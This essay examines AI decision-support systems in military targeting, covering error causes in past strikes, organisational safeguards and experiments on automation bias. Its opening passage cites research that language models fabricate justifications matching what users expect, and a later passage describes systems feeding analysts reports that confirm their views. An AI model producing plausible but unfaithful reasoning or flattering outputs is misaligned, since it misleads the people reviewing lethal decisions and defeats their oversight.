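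The Pentagon would also buy only systems that resist manipulation and reliably follow their commanders' intent. It could require vendors to supply faithful records of their models' reasoning and disclose how interpretable those models are. Finally, operators, commanders and technical maintenance staff would learn how the systems fail.

The review requirement would probably have the largest effect because it would limit how many targets a staff could approve in a day, and commanders might resist it for the same reason. The reasoning records are less certain to help. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which language models fabricated justifications that matched what users expected, and other research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. The memo calls for "faithful" records, but a reviewer may be unable to tell whether a plausible record is faithful.

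### The case that organisation decides the balance

Press reports cited by Probasco and colleagues suggest that much depends on the rules for using a program. According to these reports, staff used Israel's Gospel and Lavender targeting systems as an aid under extensive oversight before October 2023. The policy then changed, and one source said that staff no longer went through targets one by one. Testing the software alone would not have revealed that change.

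Probasco, Burtell, Helen Toner and Tim Rudner therefore examine the conditions under which these systems are used. The first three worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Rudner at New York University. Their paper's title alludes to King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia. Told that he would destroy a great empire, he attacked and lost his own. They want commanders to ask about a system's scope, its data and the people who work with it.

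Scope means the tasks and settings for which a system has been tested. A tool that calculates what a sniper can see from a given spot has a narrow scope, so testers can check it thoroughly. Some vendors have demonstrated systems closer to an all-purpose "battle buddy", which identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts courses of action and sends commands to drones. Users will probably use such a system for tasks on which nobody has tested it.

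Software can forecast where a missile will land because the missile obeys known physical laws, but some uncertainty about an enemy commander's next move will remain however much data a staff collects. Similarly, flipping a coin thousands of times shows the odds but not the next result. Probasco and colleagues contrast this limit with a Russian statement that looks forward to "eliminating uncertainty" from the assessment of a situation.

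The test for data is whether it supports the system's conclusions. One unit may send a great many reports from a single sensor while another, with poor communications, sends almost nothing, so the system's picture of events depends as much on who reported as on what happened. There may also be too few examples. Historians can supply a few hundred uprisings at most, far fewer than the weather records forecasters rely on. In such cases, an experienced analyst who knows the country may be more useful than a model.

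The third test treats the person and the program as one system, so even the wording of an output matters. A screen might show "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", or it might say that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90 percent of past cases with the same warning signs. The second wording reminds the officer that the figure describes past cases and encourages the officer to ask whether the current situation is similar.

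The CSET researchers turn these tests into five measures, all of which concern people:

- Commanders decide when, where and for what a unit may use the system, and withdraw permission when conditions change, much as they adjust rules of engagement.
- Operators train on the system and qualify to use it, with examinations for those involved in lethal decisions.
- Units renew their certification often and share performance data with specialists.
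- Each unit has an AI safety officer, which CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* calls a Responsible AI Officer.
- That officer records failures and harm, and the military considers publishing some of the reports so that others can learn from them.

Under the first measure, a commander might let software rank only targets whose records are recent and require a new manual check for all others. US doctrine currently leaves commanders considerable freedom here. According to The Decoder, even target vetting is optional.

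Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, also writing for CSET, apply this view to civilian harm. They expect the net effect to depend largely on how well leaders introduce the software and supervise its use. They also say that armed forces are familiar with the faults of current planning, while the faults of AI-supported planning are new and poorly understood. CSET describes the resulting dilemma, in which decision-makers adopt AI to reduce uncertainty but then become uncertain about when the AI will fail. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco have had direct access to Maven and recommend wider use of such systems, so they are not neutral about adoption.

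*Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation* (Vuletić, 2026) connects this position to the work of Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents. Leveson argued in 2011 that making each part more reliable and each operator more careful is not enough to make a system safe, because accidents can happen when every part does what its designers intended. She treats safety as a problem of control. Whoever keeps a system within safe limits needs the authority to act, an accurate picture of what is going on, and feedback that corrects the picture when it is wrong.

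One of Vuletić's examples is a system that labels ambiguous sensor data as hostile movement. Such a label could mislead a planning staff even if the model's estimate is sound. For example, a sensor might detect vehicles at night, and the model might give a 70 percent chance that they are hostile. The shared map shows a red symbol without the percentage. A brigade's planners see the symbol and move artillery towards the road. Planners at the division above see the artillery move and take it as confirmation that the vehicles are hostile. By morning, every course of action assumes an enemy column on that road. An analyst then learns that the vehicles were a civilian convoy and corrects the report, but the correction stays in the intelligence tool while the planners work in another program.

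Nothing in this example broke down, and each officer acted reasonably on what the screen showed. A more accurate model would make the mistake rarer, but the next wrong label would spread the same way. Leveson's approach suggests other fixes, such as showing the percentage beside the symbol on the map and having the label expire unless someone renews it. Corrections could go automatically to every plan that used the label, and a named officer could have the power to stop a plan until someone had checked it. The theory also applies to staffs without AI. The analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school was a correction that had no way of reaching the targeting database.

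Vuletić is pessimistic about AI's effect on control. He argues that faster and more closely connected systems let a local error spread before anyone notices it and make responsibility harder to assign. He would deliberately slow some decisions and have independent reviewers challenge the system's output. His article is conceptual and presents no data, and Serbia's Ministry of Defence funded the project behind it. His pessimism also doesn't follow from Leveson's theory alone, because a connection between two programs can carry a correction as well as an error.

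Others doubt that the Pentagon will provide the organisation this view requires. A Lawfare commentary argues that responsible use of AI needs an institutional commitment to avoiding wartime mistakes, and that today's Pentagon sorely lacks it.

The view that safety depends on the organisation could become impossible to disprove, since its supporters can credit good management for any success and blame bad management for any failure. The five CSET measures make it more testable. If units that adopted them let through as many errors as units that did not, that would be strong evidence against the view.

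### The questions that divide them

Supporters, critics and those who stress organisation could accept most of each other's reasoning and still disagree on six questions of fact.

- How bad is planning by people alone? Supporters need the human error rate to be high. If careful staffs already catch nearly all their mistakes, software has little left to remove, and even a few new kinds of error could outweigh the gain.
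- Do people check the advice they get? Critics expect approval to become a formality. The CSET researchers think that training and rules can prevent this, which is a claim about how officers behave under pressure.
- How does the data fail? The answer determines how often a staff faces shared-cause errors instead of scattered mistakes, and whether it can notice them in time.
- What does speed do? A staff that finishes in half the time can review its work or take on twice as many targets. Supporters tend to assume the review, and critics the extra targets.
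- Are machine-drafted plans sound? An analyst can compare a proposed target with a recent photograph. A course of action rests on guesses about what an enemy will do, so a well-written draft may hide a weak plan.
- Have outcomes improved? Savings in time and manpower do not settle this. Supporters would need to show fewer failed missions and less harm to civilians in comparable operations, including any harm from strikes that would not have taken place without the software.

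## Which human errors AI could remove

The case for AI decision support depends on how often staffs make wrong recommendations without it, and there seems to be no published figure for that. But military inquiries describe single failures in detail, and analysts have categorized the causes of strikes that harmed civilians. Both help to separate the errors that a program might catch from those it would leave in place.

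Software has the best chance of removing errors of fact, because the right answer may already be in another file. For example, staffs mistake one building or person for another, rely on stale records, or lose information between headquarters. Other errors arise because people are tired or have too much to take in. Errors of judgement include anchoring (staying too close to a first estimate), confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits a belief), and overconfidence. These are harder to remove because the person who made the mistake often decides what to ask the program.

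### Why strikes harm civilians

The largest body of evidence is CNA's collection of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia, Yemen and elsewhere. Lewis and Ilachinski report that US and allied forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian casualties between 2006 and 2008, but the number of incidents kept rising. In about half the incidents, the military had mistaken civilians for fighters and attacked them. Commanders had assumed that the targets were valid and that the civilians killed were bystanders. As in Minab, a more accurate weapon would not have prevented such errors.

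Misidentification takes two forms. Soldiers may misread someone's appearance or behaviour, or they may attach correct information to the wrong person or place. For example, a drone crew might follow a fighter's car into traffic and come out following a different one. When the target is correctly identified, civilians die mostly because the staff did not know they were there. They may have been indoors, or have arrived after the staff estimated the likely harm. Lewis and Ilachinski say that in most of the cases they reviewed, the attackers had not expected any civilian harm, which supports the argument for better information.

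*Mistakes in War* (2024), a legal study, sorts errors in US counterterrorism strikes in a similar way. One of its categories is civilians entering the target area after the weapon was released, which no software check before launch can catch.

CNA's "about half" is the share of harmful incidents that involved misidentification, so it does not give the error rate for all strikes. Suppose 100 strikes harmed civilians and 50 of them involved misidentification. Those 50 would be 0.5 percent of 10,000 strikes but 5 percent of 1,000, and in the second case software would have ten times as many errors per strike to remove.

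Lewis and Ilachinski suggest four functions with which to start:

- an alert when new people or vehicles appear near a target
- a comparison of the latest images with those behind the estimate of civilian harm
- a warning that the vehicle on the screen may no longer be the one the crew began to follow
- recognition of protective symbols such as the red cross, which Australian forces have already tried in field experiments

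They matched tools to causes by their own judgement and did not estimate how many deaths each tool would have prevented. They also named tasks they considered unsuitable for AI, including searching for a different tactic and planning an operation so that heavy force near civilians never becomes necessary. They wrote this in 2022, before staffs had language models that could draft such options.

### Overconfidence

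Planners also have to judge how sure they are. Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated planner gives each of 100 statements a 90 percent chance of being true, about 90 of them will be true. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found that when national security officials gave statements a 90 percent chance of being true, only 57 percent were.

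His sample was 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who took surveys between 2015 and 2023 at four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. Nearly three-quarters were serving officers. Each official estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, for instance that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, which produced 63,130 estimates in total. In most groups over 90 percent of the students took part, so the result does not come from a few volunteers.

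Friedman scored the officials with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better. Take the 100 statements that a planner rates at 90 percent, of which 57 are true:

**Brier score = 0.57 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.43 × (0 − 0.9)² ≈ 0.354**

If the planner had said 57 percent each time, the score would have been about 0.245. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68 percent of them did worse than 0.25. They did know something, because the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

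They were also more prone to believe something false than to dismiss something true. Of the statements they rated 10 percent likely, 32 percent were true, a gap of 22 percentage points. For statements they rated 90 percent likely, the gap was 33 points. In targeting, believing something false is the more dangerous error if the false statement is that a building belongs to the enemy.

These figures come from officials who answered survey questions quickly, without imagery, colleagues or a review, so they don't show that 43 percent of confidently chosen targets are wrong. Studies of finished intelligence work have given mixed results, as Friedman acknowledges. Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts and found them underconfident. Miller studied 199 US judgements on nuclear proliferation, which were overconfident at first but improved over the years. Friedman replies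 that first impressions anchor later analysis, and that officers under stress often have little else to go on. His results therefore probably apply better to a strike that a staff assembles in minutes than to a target it has studied for months.

Friedman tested a remedy that needed no AI, in which 689 randomly chosen officials read a short account of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Reading it took them two minutes on average. Their mean Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for 643 officials who had not read it. The gain was real but small, and the trained group would still have scored better by answering 50 percent every time. Software could go further by recording each officer's estimates and showing how often similar ones had proved right. This would require data on the estimates and their outcomes, and Friedman writes that US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted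 collecting such data because it could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. CIA director George Tenet explained the error to Congress that July. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The CIA had its street address but not its position, so an officer estimated the position from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets. That method was too crude for targeting bombs, and the estimated position turned out to be the embassy's.

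The military's databases should then have revealed the problem, but they still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Tenet added that satellite images showed no flag or seal on the building. One intelligence officer suspected that the location was wrong and telephoned colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

Both locating the target and checking it against protected sites failed. Merging the official databases would not have helped, since all of them had the same outdated entry. To catch the error, a program would have needed an outside source, such as a current diplomatic list or a local telephone directory, and an instruction to search it for what stood at the chosen point. Current software could run that search in seconds.

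The officer's assumption could easily have gone uncorrected in a system without such a source. Given the wrong coordinates and the label "arms agency", the software would have attached the label to the embassy, and every later user would have seen a record with no sign of the error. Haste mattered less here, because more time with the same maps and method would have led to the same building.

### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

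In Kunduz, the right information existed but did not reach the people who needed it. On October 3, 2015, a US AC-130U gunship destroyed the main building of a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) while supporting American special forces who were helping Afghan troops retake the city from the Taliban. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) puts the death toll at 30, and Government Executive's *US Blames Tech for Hospital Strike. But There’s More To The Story* (2016) gives the later figure of 42. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to US officials, and CENTCOM's *Oct 3 2015 Kunduz Trauma Center Strike*, the public summary of the inquiry, confirms that the hospital was correctly entered on the No Strike List, the database of protected sites.

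The gunship took off 69 minutes early, before the crew had loaded the coordinates of protected sites. On the way, one of its communications systems failed. Over the city, the aircraft evaded a threat from the ground and moved to a position from which it could not locate targets as precisely. The special forces' air controller then radioed coordinates for a compound that Afghan troops planned to raid, but the coordinates pointed to an empty field. The crew looked nearby for something that fitted and settled on the hospital, a large compound 300 metres away.

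When the navigator asked whether this was the right place, the controller asked the ground commander, who asked the Afghans. They said yes, although the Americans on the ground could not see the compound. When the aircraft later moved back over the city, the same coordinates led the crew to a different compound, the intended one. The crew asked for a fuller description and were told of an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate, which roughly matched the hospital. General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, said the crew "remained fixated on the physical description", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Human Error Mostly to Blame for Deadly Hospital Attack*. This is an example of anchoring, because the crew used their first guess to interpret the better evidence that arrived later.

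The soldiers who relayed the target information had expected to hold their position for a day and were still there on the third day. Their fatigue may have contributed, and the American Society of International Law (ASIL) lists it among the causes.

The last check failed about a minute before the crew opened fire, when they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. The staff there had the No Strike List, but The Washington Times (2015) quotes Campbell as saying that they did not realise the coordinates matched an entry on it. Software could have caught this by comparing the coordinates with the list and raising an alarm if they fell close to an entry. That takes only arithmetic, so a program without AI could have done it decades ago. The military now has crews load the protected sites before take-off, which is an equally simple remedy.

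An alarm at Bagram would have left very little time to reach the gunship, whose communications system was faulty. But the gunship fired for half an hour, and the commands took almost 20 minutes after the first calls from the hospital to understand what it was hitting, so even a late alarm could have saved some of the people inside.

Software that aimed the guns at the right building would have spared the hospital, but it would not have changed the ground commander's order. His controller had told the crew that nine men in the compound were hostile because the Taliban controlled it, a justification that violated the force's own guidance. The commander then asked for an attack that he had no authority to order. Crew members questioned the vague instructions and asked which rule allowed them to fire, but each question went back to the same people on the ground.

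The inquiry also found that the commands used too many parallel systems, and its recommendations included removing the unnecessary ones so that every headquarters would share one accurate picture. Supporters of Maven want essentially the same thing from merged data, and Kunduz is strong evidence for them on that point.

### The drone strike in Kabul, 2021

The Kabul strike is a harder test, because the people who ordered it had been watching their target for hours. On August 29, 2021, as US forces evacuated the city's airport, a drone crew killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians. Seven of the ten were children. The crew believed that Ahmadi's car carried an Islamic State bomb. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, investigated the strike. His report is secret, and the public findings come from his briefing and a short summary. *Pentagon review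 finds no violation of law in drone strike* (Axios, 2021) quotes him blaming "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns".

The mistake built up over eight hours of surveillance, according to The Intercept (2021). US forces expected an attack on the airport and interpreted Ahmadi's actions that day accordingly. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that Said told reporters many people had contributed to what he called "an aggregate process breakdown". He also pointed out that he had studied the data for weeks, while the strike team had only hours to absorb it and decide.

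That remark suggests overload, which AI is supposed to relieve. In the clearest instance, nobody noticed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch. Investigators found the child when they reviewed the footage, CBS News reports. The first function on Lewis and Ilachinski's list is an alert for new people near the target, and they say this alert and an automatic pause might have helped in Kabul. If the program had spotted the child and the crew had waited, the children might have lived.

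Even with the alert, Ahmadi might still have been killed. It would have warned the crew about the bystanders but not corrected their main error, the belief that they were following a bomber, and they might have struck the car once it had driven off. To correct that belief, the software would have needed data on where Ahmadi worked. Lewis and Ilachinski note that he reportedly stopped that day at the office of his aid organisation, which was registered with the US government's development agency. US analysts routinely check whether a suspect visits places linked to the enemy, but not whether he visits places that suggest he is harmless. A map of aid offices, clinics and schools could make that second check possible. Lewis and Ilachinski's assessment of what could have helped is an untested judgement based on press accounts.

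Such a map would probably not have removed the commander's fear of an imminent attack. A bomber could also visit an aid office, and an officer who expects an explosion within the hour has a strong reason not to wait. Better software might also have been unable to detect what the cameras had missed. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) cites the inspector general's conclusion that a lack of high-resolution video played a part.

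There is disagreement about how representative the Kabul strike was. Said warned several times against drawing wider conclusions from one unusual and hurried operation. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* responds that his own account raises doubts about the drone programme's basic methods. CNA's research gives some support to the article's view, since misidentification was behind about half the incidents it studied in Afghanistan.

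### Errors that software would inherit

The three strikes show that people make errors a program could sometimes catch. A program might still have missed these errors, because people also supply its data and decide what to ask it.

MITRE's *Breaking Past AI's Confirmation Bias* criticizes current systems for helping analysts find supporting evidence but doing little to help them find evidence against their view. An analyst convinced that a car belongs to a bomber can ask for every stop it made near a known enemy address, and the software will find them faster than any colleague. Whether foundation models will fill gaps in human cognition, as RAND hopes, therefore depends on their design. To help in Kabul, a tool would have had to search, without being asked, for signs that Ahmadi was a civilian.

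The bias can also grow with use. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023) examines the feedback loops that can develop between intelligence analysts and the systems that choose which reports each analyst sees. Suppose an analyst mostly opens reports that describe a village as hostile. The system treats this as interest and sends more of them. After a month, partly because of the first few clicks, the analyst has many reports of hostility and hasn't read the ones about the village's market and school.

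Training data can also contain past mistakes. If troops recorded dead civilians as fighters, a model trained on those records will learn to mistake civilians for fighters. Lewis and Ilachinski report that armed forces do not correct their models for estimating civilian harm against what happened in past strikes. Making such a model faster would not correct its wrong estimates.

Other errors come from what commanders want to do. At Kunduz the commander asked for an attack beyond his authority, and in Minab senior officers reportedly approved targets despite a warning that the records were old. A program may make the risk in such cases more visible, but an officer willing to accept it can still go ahead.

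### Human habits that catch errors

People working without AI also prevent mistakes, but inquiries rarely record those cases because nothing happened. Lewis and Ilachinski give two examples of tactical patience. In one, a soldier at a checkpoint fired a warning flare at an approaching car, which kept coming. The air was hazy, so he fired a second flare instead of shooting, and the driver stopped. In the other, the crew of an attack helicopter saw two figures digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. The crew didn't need to shoot at once, so they flew round for another look and saw that the figures were children.

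Such pauses depend on someone who feels free to doubt and can recognise children or a frightened driver. An automated system might imitate such pauses, but *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the US Air Force, still recommends a plan to keep analysts' skills from declining once AI takes over part of their work, for instance by building datasets for people to practise on.

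Careful management can also reduce errors without new software. After CNA's first analysis in 2009, the international force in Afghanistan changed its rules for air strikes and checkpoints. Civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year and kept falling, as did the rate per operation where analysts could measure it. CNA was assessing its own advice, and other things in the war were changing too, so the figure is only suggestive. Still, it is fairer to compare AI with a staff that learns from its errors than with one that never does. Not every reform worked. When forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots because a few had hurt civilians, soldiers lost one of their few ways to warn drivers, and total harm rose.

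### How to count the removable errors

Researchers could find out how many past errors software would have removed by running it on old cases. They would draw a random sample of past targets, including those that staffs had got right, and have the software assess each one using only the records as they stood on the day of the decision. For comparison, a group of officers would review the same files with some extra time, and a basic program would only check the targets against the No Strike List. Without these comparisons, researchers would credit the software with removing errors that a second look or a basic program would also have caught.

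Suppose the sample has 1,000 targets, of which 50 were wrong. The software flags 30 of the 50, along with 95 of the 950 sound ones, so 24 percent of its 125 alarms are correct. The researchers would next show the alarms to officers in a timed exercise, with a commander pressing for a decision. If the officers stop half of the wrong strikes that the software flagged, the software has removed 15 of the 50 errors, or 30 percent. If the simple list comparison alone would have stopped 12 of those 15, the AI has removed three errors that the comparison would have missed.

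CNA's collection of 2,000 incidents would be a useful start, but it contains only cases in which civilians were harmed, so it cannot show how often the software would raise a false alarm. The Pentagon has the files on the other strikes, but for many of them it may not know whether the target was right, because nobody went to the site afterwards. Researchers would have to send investigators to a sample of those sites or interview survivors, which would be slow and sometimes dangerous. Otherwise, they would be testing the software only on errors that somebody had already discovered.

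## Whether planners trust advice too much or too little

Officers can trust AI decision support too much, approving whatever it recommends, or too little, rejecting sound advice. Legal and ethical writers have worried mostly about too much trust. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that these writers often assume officers will trust AI too much without evidence, and ignore research showing that people are reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

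### Patriot and Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the deaths to a chain of human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking failed, as did its function for distinguishing friendly aircraft from hostile missiles, and crews by established practice left the system on its automatic settings. Crews who did so were doing what their organisation expected, so training them to be more sceptical would have addressed only part of the problem.

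Fifteen years earlier, the US cruiser Vincennes had shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own wrong judgement. Trusting the machine more could have saved the airliner, whereas the airmen in 2003 might have been saved by less trust. Neither system was a modern AI-DSS, and two accidents can't show whether too much trust is more common than too little.

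For some tasks, the right amount of trust is known. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle better and manual corrections make a crash more likely. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) uses this example to argue that putting a person in control does not by itself make a system safe. The Navy can see how every launch turns out, but a targeting staff often never learns whether a recommendation was right, so it has little basis for deciding how much to trust the software.

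### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested how cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, respond to advice. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This group came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which used the same task.

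Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail shape with a guide. They played five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to answer. Five of these ten rounds were easier, and in the other five the image completely hid one of the three features.

After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could keep or change their answer. The survey described the team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and could not change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

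Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias and algorithm aversion using only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those rounds participants could see the correct answer for themselves.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
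| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong (95% interval) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures are shares of all analysed trials, including those in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. The estimates in the last row are more useful because they come from a regression on 870 trials with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. By this measure, cadets switched to wrong advice about one time in twelve, less than half as often as the public.

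The cadets did not necessarily catch the other eleven. A cadet who first gave a wrong answer and then received the same one from the AI had nothing to change and does not count as following bad advice, but a real planning staff would let that error through.

### What the cadets' results can support

The trial counts give reason to doubt Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would suggest strong aversion if, as the paper says, the AI had contradicted the participant's first answer in every trial analysed. But there seem to be too many trials for that. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and about 44 percent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 trials with advice. The paper analyses 516, so it seems to have included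 nearly all of them, whether or not the AI disagreed with the cadet.

If the advice was correct in about half of those trials, then 229 is almost nine in ten of the trials with correct advice, and distrust is unlikely to explain so many. Cadets had identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice, so in most of these trials the AI's advice probably matched a correct answer they had already given. Only a few dozen cadets may have rejected correct advice that contradicted their own answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

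The result on automation bias is better supported, but the reason for it is unclear. The public may have had good reason to take advice because they were close to guessing, scoring 52 percent in practice on a task with two possible answers. However, the gap remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training in AI and decision-making made the difference, but say they cannot prove it. In their regression, neither background in AI nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice.

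The groups also answered three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widely known. The researchers argue that this matters little because the task requires no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But the cadets were volunteers, who may have been more interested in the subject than the 293 who did not complete the survey.

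Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the advice was labeled "extensively tested", while the label made almost no difference to the public. The paper treats the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, because a tested system should deserve more trust. But the advice was right or wrong at random, so advice with the better label was no more accurate. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, and they might also trust a vendor's claim too readily.

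The experiment's main limitation is that it tested only one form of automation bias, accepting a wrong recommendation. It did not test the other form, failing to act when the system gives no alert, because participants who received no advice could not revise their answers. Officials described this second form when they said some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated records before the Minab strike.

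### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn's full survey suggests that a little knowledge of AI can increase reliance on it. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. Participants at the bottom of the index had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent at the top. For familiarity alone, the figures were 19, 29 and 22 percent. Their explanation is that beginners know enough to feel confident about AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

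These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance, not error. The survey also had few real experts, and only 25 of its roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions fully. Kahn and colleagues' later regression found no effect of background among the younger participants, although it did not test for a rise and fall. If the curve is real, a short introductory course could leave officers more inclined to follow a program's advice than no course at all. That would matter for Maven, which has more than 100,000 users who cannot all be specialists.

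### Experiments with serving personnel

Students identifying aircraft are in a very different position from officers approving strikes. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to the officers' situation by testing 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a detailed replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was greatest when the strike was likely to cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants were given more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

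This is the best evidence against the prediction that soldiers will approve anything a program proposes. However, lower approval is a mistake only if the software's recommendations deserved as much confidence as the officers'. An armed force that wants to protect civilians might welcome some extra hesitation before a strike that could kill many of them. Removing that hesitation is safe only if people then approve the sound recommendations and still reject the unsound ones. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations", but the abstract does not report how many wrong recommendations participants caught.

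The participants also knew they were in a study, and no real unit was waiting for their decision. Shereshevsky warns against relying on one study with clear limitations. His result seems to conflict with press reports that Israeli operators approved targets from the Lavender system within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were prepared to accept. If so, that level mattered more than how much any individual operator trusted the system.

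*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey that asked US officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about their trust in AI but did not have them use it. Each officer read nine short scenarios about a large war in which the Army used a new AI-enabled technology. The scenarios varied the technology's accuracy and purpose, how much control people kept, how many civilians died, and other features. *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's summary for the Modern War Institute, describes a convenience sample of nearly one hundred officers.

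On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. It was 0.68 when people shared control with the machine and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust was lowest, at 0.47, for systems that caused the most civilian deaths. International regulation raised trust, but use of the same technology by China or Russia made no clear difference.

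So these officers say their trust would depend on accuracy and consequences, as it should. But the scenarios included the system's precision and the number of civilians killed, which a planner has to estimate. Lushenko also measured attitudes to military technology in general and didn't give the officers a recommendation to accept or reject. When he put the scenarios to nearly 500 officer cadets at US universities, they were more willing than the senior officers to accept less accurate systems, especially if the systems contributed a lot to the mission. A staff's caution may therefore depend partly on which officers use the system.

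### Trust after months of good advice

Participants in all these studies spent only minutes with an unfamiliar system. A planner may use Maven every day, and people who use a system that is nearly always right come to see checking it as a waste of time. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people consistently made more automation-bias errors with highly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* also reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift.

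The effect was large in an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, reports that the least experienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

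The cadets did far better than that, and differences in study design may explain part of the gap. They had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, and they could check the aircraft against a guide. They had not first been shown ten correct suggestions in a row, which could have led them to trust the advice. A mammogram is also harder to judge than the shape of a wing. Target vetting is probably more like reading a mammogram, because an officer looking at a roof from above has no guide to confirm what is inside.

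High accuracy can still outweigh poor checking. Suppose again that a staff without AI lets through 2 errors in every 100 decisions. With a program that is wrong once in 100 decisions, the staff would let through only one, even if nobody checked the program's advice. The staff would then be safer, as long as it made no more decisions than before and the program stayed accurate. If distribution shift raised the program's error rate to 10 percent, 10 errors in every 100 decisions would get through, and people who had stopped checking would be slow to notice.

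Field testimony suggests that some users grow more trusting over time. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, described an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to trust it. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea of why the machine had flagged them. This is one soldier's experience, told second-hand, and nobody has said how many of the targets were wrong. If they were all sound, he was correct to accept them, but he could hardly have told a sound target from a wrong one. His trust also grew as he used the system, and a one-off survey cannot capture that kind of change.

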